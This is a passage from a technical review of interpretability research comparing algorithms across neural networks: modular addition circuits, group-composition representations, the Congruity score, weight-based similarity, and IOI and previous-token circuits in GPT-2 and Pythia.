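Zhong and colleagues measured the difference in two ways. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the responses are identical and the measure is 1. Distance irrelevance is low if the correct answer's logit depends on how far apart the two numbers are, as it does in that algorithm. They also deleted all but a few of the circles from the embeddings to see which sums the networks then got wrong.

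| | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

With a single circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely when the numbers were certain distances apart. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

The two networks had the same design except that the clock network learned its attention weights, while the pizza network gave every token equal weight. Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with mixtures of the two kinds of attention. As the share of learned attention increased, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock. In wider networks, this change came at a higher share. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. A narrow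 network could therefore learn the clock while a wider but otherwise identical one learned the pizza.

Depth also mattered. About 34% of the one-layer transformers placed their numbers on clean circles, but only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these arrangements for later. Someone who had studied only the one-layer networks with circles would have known two algorithms in detail, but not what most of the deeper networks were doing.

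### The case for a single algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the number that belongs to both cosets.

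A neuron can pick out a coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. With 66 numbers, the function $\cos(2\pi \cdot 11x/66)$ has exactly the same value at 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6. With 67 numbers this is impossible, because 67 is prime, but $\cos(2\pi \cdot 11x/67)$ comes close, with values of 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of nearly equivalent numbers an approximate coset. On their account, the network uses a few frequencies, has neurons at each frequency respond to approximate cosets that contain the answer, and adds up the results. Only the right answer gets full support at every frequency, although wrong answers get support at some.

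They proved that a few frequencies are enough. If a network uses $m$ randomly chosen frequencies for $n$ numbers, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, four frequencies are enough for 59 numbers and nine for 59,000. The number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of $n$ in trained clock, pizza and plain MLP networks. McCracken and colleagues replaced first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves in networks of one to four layers, which mostly preserved accuracy. With 66 numbers, networks of every type tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

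This is good evidence that the networks have something in common, but it doesn't contradict what Zhong and colleagues found. McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template that very different clock and pizza circuits can both implement, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. Whether the circuits count as one mechanism or two depends on how detailed the description is. The template predicts how many frequencies a network will use, but not that deleting circles will damage a pizza network more than a clock network.

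McCracken and colleagues also found that an MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings uses all the available frequencies, about half as many as there are numbers. Adding layers or learned embeddings cuts this to a handful. They don't know why, and they say the network may then be learning something significantly different.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise naturally in these networks at all. They looked at what the first MLP layer receives from attention. In the simplest model, a neuron with frequency $f$ receives

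$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi^L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi^R), \quad \theta_a = 2\pi fa/n$$

where the two phases, $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$, are fixed for each neuron. If the phases are equal, this becomes

$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

The neurons then depend on the inputs only through the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues and found that two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in what its neurons received at one frequency, and that the points formed the pizza's disc. In hundreds of networks they trained themselves, the phases were also distributed in nearly the same way with both kinds of attention.

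They conclude that the two types of network are very close by every measure, but their tables don't fully support this. The statistic they used to compare the types, which is zero for identical distributions, came to about 0.03 for the phases but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, a gap they label "very strong". They also report that some neurons in the networks with learned attention receive an extra term that depends directly on $a+b$, as the clock would require. It seems likely that the supposed clock networks are mostly pizza networks with some multiplication added. That would make the two types closer than Zhong and colleagues thought, but still not interchangeable for predicting what an ablation will do.

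Researchers agree that the frequencies vary from one training run to the next. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, proved for two-layer networks that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that which one comes to dominate depends on the neuron's random starting weights. A network's particular frequencies are therefore about as arbitrary as the numbering of its attention heads.

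### Representations or cosets

The numbers on a clock face form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, where every member has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group, called $S_5$, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. A network can also learn to combine reorderings from examples, and two teams who trained the same kind of network to do this reached different conclusions about how it works.

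Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, thought that the networks use representations. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each member $g$ of the group, so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining members. On this reading, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each possible answer $c$ the logit

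$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $c^{-1}$ is the reordering that undoes $c$. The trace is largest when $c$ equals $ab$. The clock is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

In the network they studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The sign representation records only whether a reordering takes an odd or an even number of swaps, while the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard representation of $ab$ raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

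Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation. They thought the networks use cosets, which in $S_5$ include sets such as "all reorderings that move object 1 to place 5". One example neuron gives each of the two input reorderings a value between −4 and 4 and adds the values, which cancel exactly when the combined reordering belongs to the neuron's coset. With enough neurons of this kind, the network can identify the answer. In 228 networks trained on $S_5$ and its six-object counterpart, more than 99% of the neurons had values that depended on cosets to some degree.

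The logits could not show which algorithm the network used. With the standard representation, the trace equals the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and no other answer scores more than 2. A network that counts how many of the 25 cosets of the form "object $i$ goes to place $j$" contain both $ab$ and $c$ would give every answer a score exactly one higher. Stander and colleagues argued on similar grounds that most of the earlier evidence for representations supports cosets equally well.

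They relied on interventions instead. For example, they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that a neuron would respond whenever its two inputs didn't cancel, whether their sum was positive or negative. The average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. The coset account predicts an improvement, and they saw no reason why the representation account would.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that these interventions were weaker evidence for the coset account than they had seemed. They ran the interventions on a network for which they knew that account could not be right, and got similar results.

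Wu and colleagues then set a harder test by turning each explanation into a program that uses a network's weights to guarantee a minimum accuracy, without trying every input. A better explanation should give a higher guarantee or a faster program. The program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for all 100 networks. The one based on the representation account did no better, because that account doesn't explain how ReLU units multiply matrices.

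Wu and colleagues' own explanation combines the two. They found that each neuron's weights have the form $\mathbf{a}^\top \rho(g)\,\mathbf{b}$, where $\mathbf{b}$ comes from a small set of vectors that the matrices $\rho(g)$ only rearrange. For the standard representation, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Weights of this form both follow a representation and are constant on cosets, and Wu and colleagues proved that any weights with both properties have this form. So both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons work together.

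The combined account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. A full circuit for the standard representation needs 25 neurons, while one for the other needs 100.

The new account guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, and computing the guarantee took about a third as long as trying every input. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the failures were networks that visibly did not fit the account, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of those they trained. They add that a low guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic. No result decided between representations and cosets, and the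 more detailed account includes both in the networks it fits.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this picture. It proves that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single representation (together with its mirror image, where that differs) and to weights of the form $\mathbf{a}^\top \rho(g)\,\mathbf{b}$. The proof covers two-layer networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU and train on every possible pair.

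A neuron may end up with any of several representations. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random initialization, and the networks varied in which representations they learned and how many. Transformers learned fewer than MLPs, despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a family of possible circuits, but which of these a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary. A researcher who finds the standard representation in one network therefore knows to look for it in the next, but can't assume it will be there.

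### Addition in a language model

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and a single model may use more than one method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Quirke and Barez in which transformers split multi-digit addition into parallel streams, one per digit, and use different algorithms for different positions.

Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested whether Gemma-2-2b, a model with about two billion parameters, adds long numbers the way it adds short ones. They varied the length of each number from one to eight digits, giving 64 kinds of problem. For each kind, they used activation patching on 1,000 pairs of problems to measure how much of the right answer each attention head could restore.

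The important heads changed with the type of problem. When both numbers had the same length, most of the important heads were in layers 14 to 17. When one number had a single digit, they formed one cluster in the early layers and another in the later ones, and the heads differed depending on which number was shorter. For the remaining problems, the important heads were spread through the model and included many from the other two groups. The model added two single digits with a circuit unlike any of the others, and Sun and colleagues suspect that it has memorised those sums.

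They interpret these differences as sharp changes of algorithm, but they compared only how much each head mattered. Two different sets of heads could carry out the same steps, and a single set could carry out different steps on different inputs. They also left out the MLP blocks, reasoning that attention heads do the algorithmic work and MLP blocks mainly retrieve facts. But in the small networks that do modular addition, the MLP layer does much of the calculation. The model's accuracy also fell as the numbers got longer, so some of the circuits for long sums may belong to a method that mostly fails.

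This experiment varied the length of the numbers rather than the size of the model, but the result still affects what a study of a small model can show about a large one. A circuit that explains four-digit addition in Gemma-2-2b may not explain eight-digit addition even in the same model. If a larger model is better at long sums, comparing the two models only on short sums would miss the problems where their methods are most likely to differ.

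## Testing two models for a shared algorithm without describing it

Causal abstraction needs an explicit algorithm to test. Nobody has written down exactly how Gemma-2-2b adds eight-digit numbers, so the method can't show whether a larger model adds them the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference paper, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva try to establish that two models run the same algorithm without saying what the algorithm is. If that works, researchers could interpret a small model and show that a large one is equivalent to it, without interpreting the large one separately.

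### Comparing everything that could run an algorithm

Sun and Toneva call an algorithm that explains a model an "interpretation" and call any model it explains an "implementation" of that algorithm. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. For example, "strike out the repeated name" and "find the name that occurs only once" are two wordings of the same procedure for indirect object identification (IOI) if every network that fits one description also fits the other.

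The definition covers whole sets of implementations because, as Méloux and colleagues showed, one circuit can fit many algorithms and one algorithm many circuits. It also allows for degrees. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sets of implementations of interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$. The distance between the interpretations is

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) = d_H(S_1, S_2)$$

where $d_H$, the Hausdorff distance, is how far the most isolated member of either set is from the nearest member of the other. The interpretations are equivalent to within $\varepsilon$ if this distance is less than $\varepsilon$.

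The definition works only at a fixed level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that without a fixed level, any two models that give the same answers count as equivalent. In part of the proof, they consider a third network that runs both models side by side and averages their answers. Since the two models always agree, the third network gives the same answers, and each original model is a correct abstraction of it, however differently the two work.

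### The Congruity score

Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva sample them. Their procedure, Congruity, takes two models and repeats the following steps for $n$ rounds, starting with a total $s$ of zero:

1. Make two variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task. If a head plays no role in IOI, changing its output should leave the algorithm intact.
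2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
3. Take one variant of the first model. If it is at least as close to the first model's other variant as to a variant of the second model, add 1 to $s$.
4. Do the same starting from the second model.

The score is then

$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Each round adds 0, 1 or 2 to $s$, so $s/n$ lies between 0 and 2. If the two models' variants are thoroughly mixed, each comparison succeeds about half the time, so $s/n$ and the score are both about 1. If variants are always closest to their own model, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

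The distance between two variants depends on how well a linear map can turn the activations of one into those of the other. In the formal definition,

$$d_{\text{repr}}(R_1, R_2) = \max\left(\inf_{\|A\| \le 1} \|AH_1 - H_2\|,\ \inf_{\|B\| \le 1} \|H_1 - BH_2\|\right)$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two sets of representations and $H_1$ and $H_2$ join together all the hidden activations in each. The maps $A$ and $B$ may rotate or shrink activations but not stretch them. The formula takes the smallest error that any such map achieves in each direction, and keeps the larger of the two. Rotating a model's activations therefore makes no difference, and neither does reordering them.

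Here is an example with invented distances and four rounds:

| Round | Within model 1 | Within model 2 | Between models | Added to $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

The total is 4, so $s/n$ is 1 and the score is 1. If the distance between the models were 0.6 in every round, all eight comparisons would succeed, so $s/n$ would be 2 and the score 0. With seven successes, $s/n$ would be 1.75 and the score 0.25.

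### Six ways to recognise a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tried the score on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for one task, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, since ten different numbers between 1 and 10 must include all of them.

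They compiled each algorithm into a transformer, then made 100 more transformers that reproduced its internal steps as well as its answers. These had two to six layers, two to eight attention heads and activation vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers. Each of the 600 got at least 96% of lists right.

Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm and low between models with different ones. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and the counting algorithms. Sun and Toneva suggest that the score could therefore also measure broad similarity. However, the 0.43 appears to be an average over all 16 pairings of the sorting algorithms, including each algorithm with itself. If those four self-comparisons scored close to 1, the average between different sorting algorithms would be only about 0.24.

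Whether 0.24 or 0.43 is the right score for two sorting algorithms depends on the level of description. They are the same if the description is "sort, then check", and different if it includes how they check. Sun and Toneva say that the level of description depends entirely on which changes produce the variants. A researcher who uses Congruity therefore still chooses a level of description by deciding which parts of a model to alter, and may not notice doing so.

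### GPT-2 and Pythia on indirect object identification

Sun and Toneva tested language models on the IOI task, using models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families with 85 million (apparently not counting embeddings) to 2.9 billion parameters. Circuit studies by Merullo et al. and Tigges et al. had already reported one circuit shared by two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one shared by the Pythia models, so Sun and Toneva knew what result to expect.

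They made ten variants of each model by altering heads outside its circuit. As a model processed a sentence in which John gives Mary something, they replaced those heads' outputs with their outputs from a sentence in which Mary gives it to John. They then compared activations on 200 sentences.

Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two. Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-2.8B is equivalent to Pythia-160M on this task, and that interpreting the smaller model, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters, is therefore enough. If the two family averages include each model's score with itself, they overstate the agreement between models of different sizes.

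Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected: Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that the heads that copy the right name to the output may be similar in these models. The score may have been wrong about these pairs, or the circuit studies may have missed something the models share. The experiment can't show which, because it used those studies to decide which models should match.

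A third experiment shows that a score is hard to interpret on its own. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token in ordinary text with how it labels parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens, and no different for articles and prepositions. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, whose prediction they had expected to depend mostly on grammar. The baseline of 0.48 in this experiment is higher than the average among the sorting algorithms. A score of 0.5 could therefore indicate a partly shared algorithm in one experiment and nothing unusual in another.

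### How much of the large model researchers still have to examine

To make variants of Pythia-2.8B, Sun and Toneva had to know which of its heads don't matter for IOI, and they relied on circuits that researchers had already located. The experiment therefore tested whether Congruity would match the results of an earlier examination of the model. It didn't avoid the extrapolator's circle, in which someone has to examine the large model before relying on findings from the small one.

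Sun and Toneva reply to this concern that the method needs only a list of parts that researchers can remove one at a time without changing the model's behaviour, not a complete circuit. Activation patching can produce that list with fairly little compute. This would save a lot of work, since finding the smallest possible circuit is computationally intractable and explaining one usually takes a long time. Researchers would still need the large model's weights and have to run patching experiments on it.

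Parts that don't matter individually can also matter together. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one has no effect, but removing both could ruin the model's performance. A variant with both altered might no longer run the original algorithm. Checking each variant's answers would catch the obvious failures.

A more serious difficulty is that the permutation experiment made its variants differently. Its models had different weights and often different numbers of layers, whereas all ten variants of a language model have the same weights and differ only in what some heads output. The distance between two of these variants shows how much the unused heads disturb the activations, not how much two independently trained implementations would differ. Retrained copies of each model, where they exist, would make a better comparison because they differ only in the training run,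 but someone would still have to check that they had learned the same algorithm.

A high score also doesn't mean that two models have the same circuit in detail. For instance, Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models use more components for the task, a difference Congruity is meant to ignore. A score of 0.9 is therefore little help in predicting the effect of removing a particular head from Pythia-2.8B.

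### How different models can get a perfect score

Congruity adds the results of comparisons starting from each model, so a failure in one direction can cancel a success in the other. Suppose the first model's variants are always 0.1 apart, the second model's are 0.8 apart, and the distance between the models is 0.5. The first model's variants are then like a tight cluster inside a wide ring of the second's. Every comparison from the first model succeeds and every comparison from the second fails. Each round adds 1 to $s$, so the score is a perfect 1, even though the distances make the models easy to tell apart.

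The formal definition has the same weakness. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of success from each model, congruity is $1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$. Two identical sets of variants, sampled in the same way, give $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$ and a score of 1, but $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$ also give 1. This could happen with a small and a large model if altering the unused heads disturbs one much more than the other. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would show the difference.

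The measure of distance can also mislead. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied two-layer linear networks, which compute $\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_2 W_1 \mathbf{x}$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations but not the output. Using this and other changes that leave the answers the same, Braun and colleagues could pick a network whose hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant.

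The simplest way to change a network's activations without changing its output is to double the hidden activations and halve the weights that read them. Under Sun and Toneva's formal definition, the two networks are still some distance apart, because the linear maps used to compare them may not stretch the activations. Braun and colleagues also found that networks must arrange their activations in a way that reflects the task if they are to withstand noise in their weights, though not to withstand noise in their inputs. The activations of trained models may therefore be less arbitrary than the algebra allows, depending on how robust to weight noise training makes them.

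Comparing activations across model sizes is harder still if networks store more features than they have neurons, an arrangement known as superposition. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out what this does to three standard linear measures, including linear regression. Suppose two networks store the same $n$ features in $m$ neurons each, using unrelated random mixtures. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, the expected similarity is about

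$$\frac{m}{n}$$

Two networks that represent exactly the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons have a similarity score of about 0.1, although the features may still be recoverable. In simulations, pairs that shared only some of their features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them but packed them more tightly. A small model has fewer neurons for its features, so a low similarity to a large model could reflect tight packing rather than a different algorithm. Liu and colleagues restored much of the lost similarity by comparing recovered features instead of raw activations.

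Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the same inputs produce similar activations in two networks. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute exactly the same function while their linear CKA score tends to zero. Congruity is less exposed to such problems than a single similarity score because it compares the distance between models with the distances within them. But variants with the same weights also share the same scaling and mixture of features, so the distances within a model don't show how much those choices matter.

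Finally, a linear map can't straighten a curve, so if two models store a quantity along differently curved paths, the distance between them may be large even when they use the quantity in the same way. Sun and Toneva acknowledge this and say that the theory would also work with more flexible measures. But more flexibility would bring back the earlier problem with alignment maps.

### What the theorems guarantee

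Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate the distance between two interpretations to the distance between the models' activations. The upper bound is

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + d_{\text{repr}}(R_1, R_2) + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$$

Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure interpretive compression, which is the greatest distance between any two implementations of the same interpretation. The other terms come from the assumptions:

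- At every layer, a linear map can predict model $i$'s outputs from its activations, and another can predict the activations from the outputs, both with an error below $\delta_i$.
- The two models' outputs differ by less than $\Delta$.
- The distance between implementations depends only on properties that the activations reveal, with an error below $\omega$.
- At least one implementation of the second interpretation, built on the first model's architecture, also has activations that meet the first condition.

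A coarse explanation has many implementations, some of them far apart, so its compression is high. If $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are both 2, the bound is at least 4, even for two models with identical activations. Similar activations are therefore weaker evidence of a shared set of implementations when the explanation is coarse, which is another instance of the dilemma of grain.

Measuring compression can require many random alterations. Suppose it takes 100 small regions to cover the set of implementations, and a random alteration lands in each region 1% of the time. By Sun and Toneva's formula, about 760 alterations are enough to be 95% confident that the estimate is nearly right. The IOI test, which estimated congruity but not compression, used ten variants per model.

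The lower bound is supposed to show that very different activations imply different algorithms. Let $D$ be the distance between the two models' activations, and let $\sigma$ be the sum of the three error terms $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\Delta$. If two interpretations are equivalent to within $\varepsilon$, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{D - \sigma}{L + 1}$$

where $L$ limits how much the activations can change when the circuit changes slightly. But a lemma in the paper's own appendix proves, from the same assumptions, that

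$$D \le \sigma$$

The numerator is therefore never positive, so the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is zero or negative, and any distance satisfies it.

This happens because the first assumption is so strong. If each model's activations are nearly a linear function of its outputs, and the two models' outputs nearly agree, then their activations must nearly agree as well, whatever mechanism each model uses. The assumption is also unlikely to hold with a small $\delta_i$ in the early layers of a real language model, because those layers have not yet computed which name occurs twice. Sun and Toneva describe similar representations as necessary and sufficient for equivalence, but their experiments support the method better than these theorems do.

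### Swapping activations between models

*Model Alignment Search* also compares two networks without a description of their algorithm, but does so by intervening on them. It learns a rotation for each network, copies the part of the activations that affects behaviour from one network into the other, and checks whether the second then behaves as the first would have. It does this in both directions and reports the worse result, so a success in one direction can't make up for a failure in the other.

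In one experiment, networks received a series of symbols and had to produce the same number of symbols. Some were recurrent networks, which keep a running count in their hidden state, and others were two-layer transformers, which recompute the count at every step. The hidden states of the two types were fairly similar by CKA and a related measure, but swapping them between types mostly failed. Congruity is also based on similar activations, so it could wrongly indicate a shared algorithm too.

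Swaps can also reveal a match that similarity measures miss. One measure gave a low score to the embeddings of two recurrent networks that differed only in their random starting weights, but swapping the embeddings worked well. Most of the networks in these experiments were small. The largest were copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that the experimenter had fine-tuned to be either toxic or harmless. Swaps worked better between two toxic copies than between a toxic and a harmless one. But all the copies came from the same model, so the result doesn't show that the method works across model sizes. A successful swap may also use information that the networks don't normally rely on.

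### Comparing the weights directly

Both methods depend on a choice of inputs, so they can miss a mechanism that those inputs don't trigger. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid this by comparing weights. They use networks that multiply linear functions of the input together in place of the usual nonlinear functions, which makes every output a polynomial. Two polynomials agree on all inputs only if their coefficients match once equivalent terms are combined. The measure, tensor similarity, is

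$$\mathrm{sim}(a, b) = \frac{a^\top M b}{\sqrt{a^\top M a}\,\sqrt{b^\top M b}}$$

where the vectors $a$ and $b$ list the two networks' coefficients and the matrix $M$ combines equivalent terms and weights them. The result is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's.

To test tensor similarity, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to read digits and then gave it a backdoor, so that it answered "9" when a small black diamond appeared in the image. The backdoor worked 96% of the time. For each measure, they calculated how much more alike two versions of the network were when both came from before the backdoor was added, or both from after, than when one came from each. Comparing outputs on ordinary images gave a gap of only 0.09. Tensor similarity, which uses no images, gave 0.24, or 0.43 when they looked only at the output for "9". Comparing outputs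 on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that requires knowing about the diamond in advance.

Two networks with a score of 1 compute the same function, but they may compute it by different steps. Comparing matching parts of the networks could help show whether the steps are the same, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest comparing individual paths through a model as a next step. The largest model they tested was a two-layer transformer with a modified form of attention. The method can't compare GPT-2 with Pythia because both use ordinary nonlinear functions that don't reduce to polynomials.

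## Comparing circuits across model sizes

Most of the evidence on whether GPT-2, Pythia and larger models share mechanisms comes from comparing circuits. Researchers find the circuit for a task in each model, work out what its heads do, and look for counterparts in the other models. Two circuits can match in some respects but not others, so the answer depends partly on which respects the researchers examine.

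### Five ways for circuits to correspond

Trott lists five axes of correspondence:

- Function: heads in both models do the same job, such as copying the token that came next last time.
- Position: the heads sit in the same layer or, in models of different depths, at the same relative depth.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training, for instance after the same number of tokens.
- Relation: they have similar connections to other parts of the model. An induction head, for example, relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token.
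- Configuration: they occupy a similar region, or form a similar geometric shape, in the space of weights or activations.

Trott counts induction heads as a good match in function, development, relation and relative position. They match in relation partly because he defines an induction head as one half of a pair. Olsson and colleagues' behavioural test doesn't check for the other half.

Trott argues that even if a shared function is enough to call two circuits the same, agreement on several axes should make us more confident in the match. Disagreement can also be informative, for example if a circuit forms later in one model and the delay is associated with some other difference between the models.

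### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott tried out two of the axes, development and position, on one of the simplest kinds of head, which attends to the token just before the current one. He used nine training runs each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed. For every head $h$, he measured the average share of attention that goes to the previous token:

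$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + \dots + A_h(n, n-1)}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence and $A_h(i, j)$ is the head's attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. The sentences came from ten English stories, and Trott repeated the measurement at 16 points in training.

In all four sizes, the strongest head's score began to climb at around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all the runs. In larger models, the score started to climb a little earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The average correlation between two runs' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that stay flat, rise once and level off will correlate strongly if they rise at about the same time, so these correlations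 are less impressive than they look. Pythia's checkpoints are also far apart around the start of the climb (steps 256, 512 and 1,000), which makes small differences in onset hard to measure.

The position of the heads was less regular. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, they tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but their position showed little other regularity. Someone who had studied one run could have predicted when such a head would appear in the next, but not exactly which layer it would appear in.

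Trott answers several objections to this kind of research. One is that interpretability aims to understand individual models, so its findings don't need to generalise. He grants that generalisability would not matter if that were the only aim, but points out that many researchers say they are looking for universal circuits. Another objection is that previous-token heads are too simple, and the Pythia models too alike, for the study to show much. Trott chose an easy case on purpose, reasoning that if generalisation is possible at all, it should be possible here. The study is therefore a useful check, although success in the easiest case is little evidence that circuits will generalise in harder ones.

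A third, practical objection is that most developers don't release retrained copies or checkpoints. Trott thinks the problem is worse, because companies and laboratories build models for their own purposes, so the models that exist are not a representative sample of those that could exist. He still thinks researchers can make progress with Pythia and OLMo 2, another open family, and notes that studying position or relation doesn't require checkpoints.

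He also acknowledges that he measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about function, the one axis he considers necessary.

### From small transformers to Chinchilla

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues used how models develop during training as evidence. They followed 34 transformers through training and ablated single attention heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, most of the improvement in in-context learning came in a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. Changing the architecture in a way that shifted the formation of induction heads also shifted the improvement.

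This is good evidence that the two are connected, and it covers models of many sizes. In the large models, though, the evidence is only correlational, so something else that formed at the same time could have been partly responsible.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) applies circuit analysis to a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, to study how it answers multiple-choice questions. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, cite the result as a sign that mechanisms persist as models grow. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, calls the evidence mixed, because the standard techniques worked on Chinchilla but gave only a partial understanding of what the components meant. Both descriptions can be right. A technique developed on small models can work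 on a large one without finding the same mechanism there.

Sun and Toneva treated GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium as sharing a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), relying on *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2024), which studied GPT-2 medium. Merullo and colleagues also compared that model's IOI circuit with its circuit for a task about the colours of objects. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), 78% of the attention heads in the IOI circuit also belonged to the other circuit. Merullo and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that the shared heads might instead be ones that every task requires.

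### The IOI circuit in Pythia

The most detailed comparison across sizes is by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for the main steps of the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. In the sentence about John and Mary, those steps are:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
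2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this on, so that later heads attend less to "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

At the last step there are also copy suppression heads, which lower the logits of names that have already appeared.

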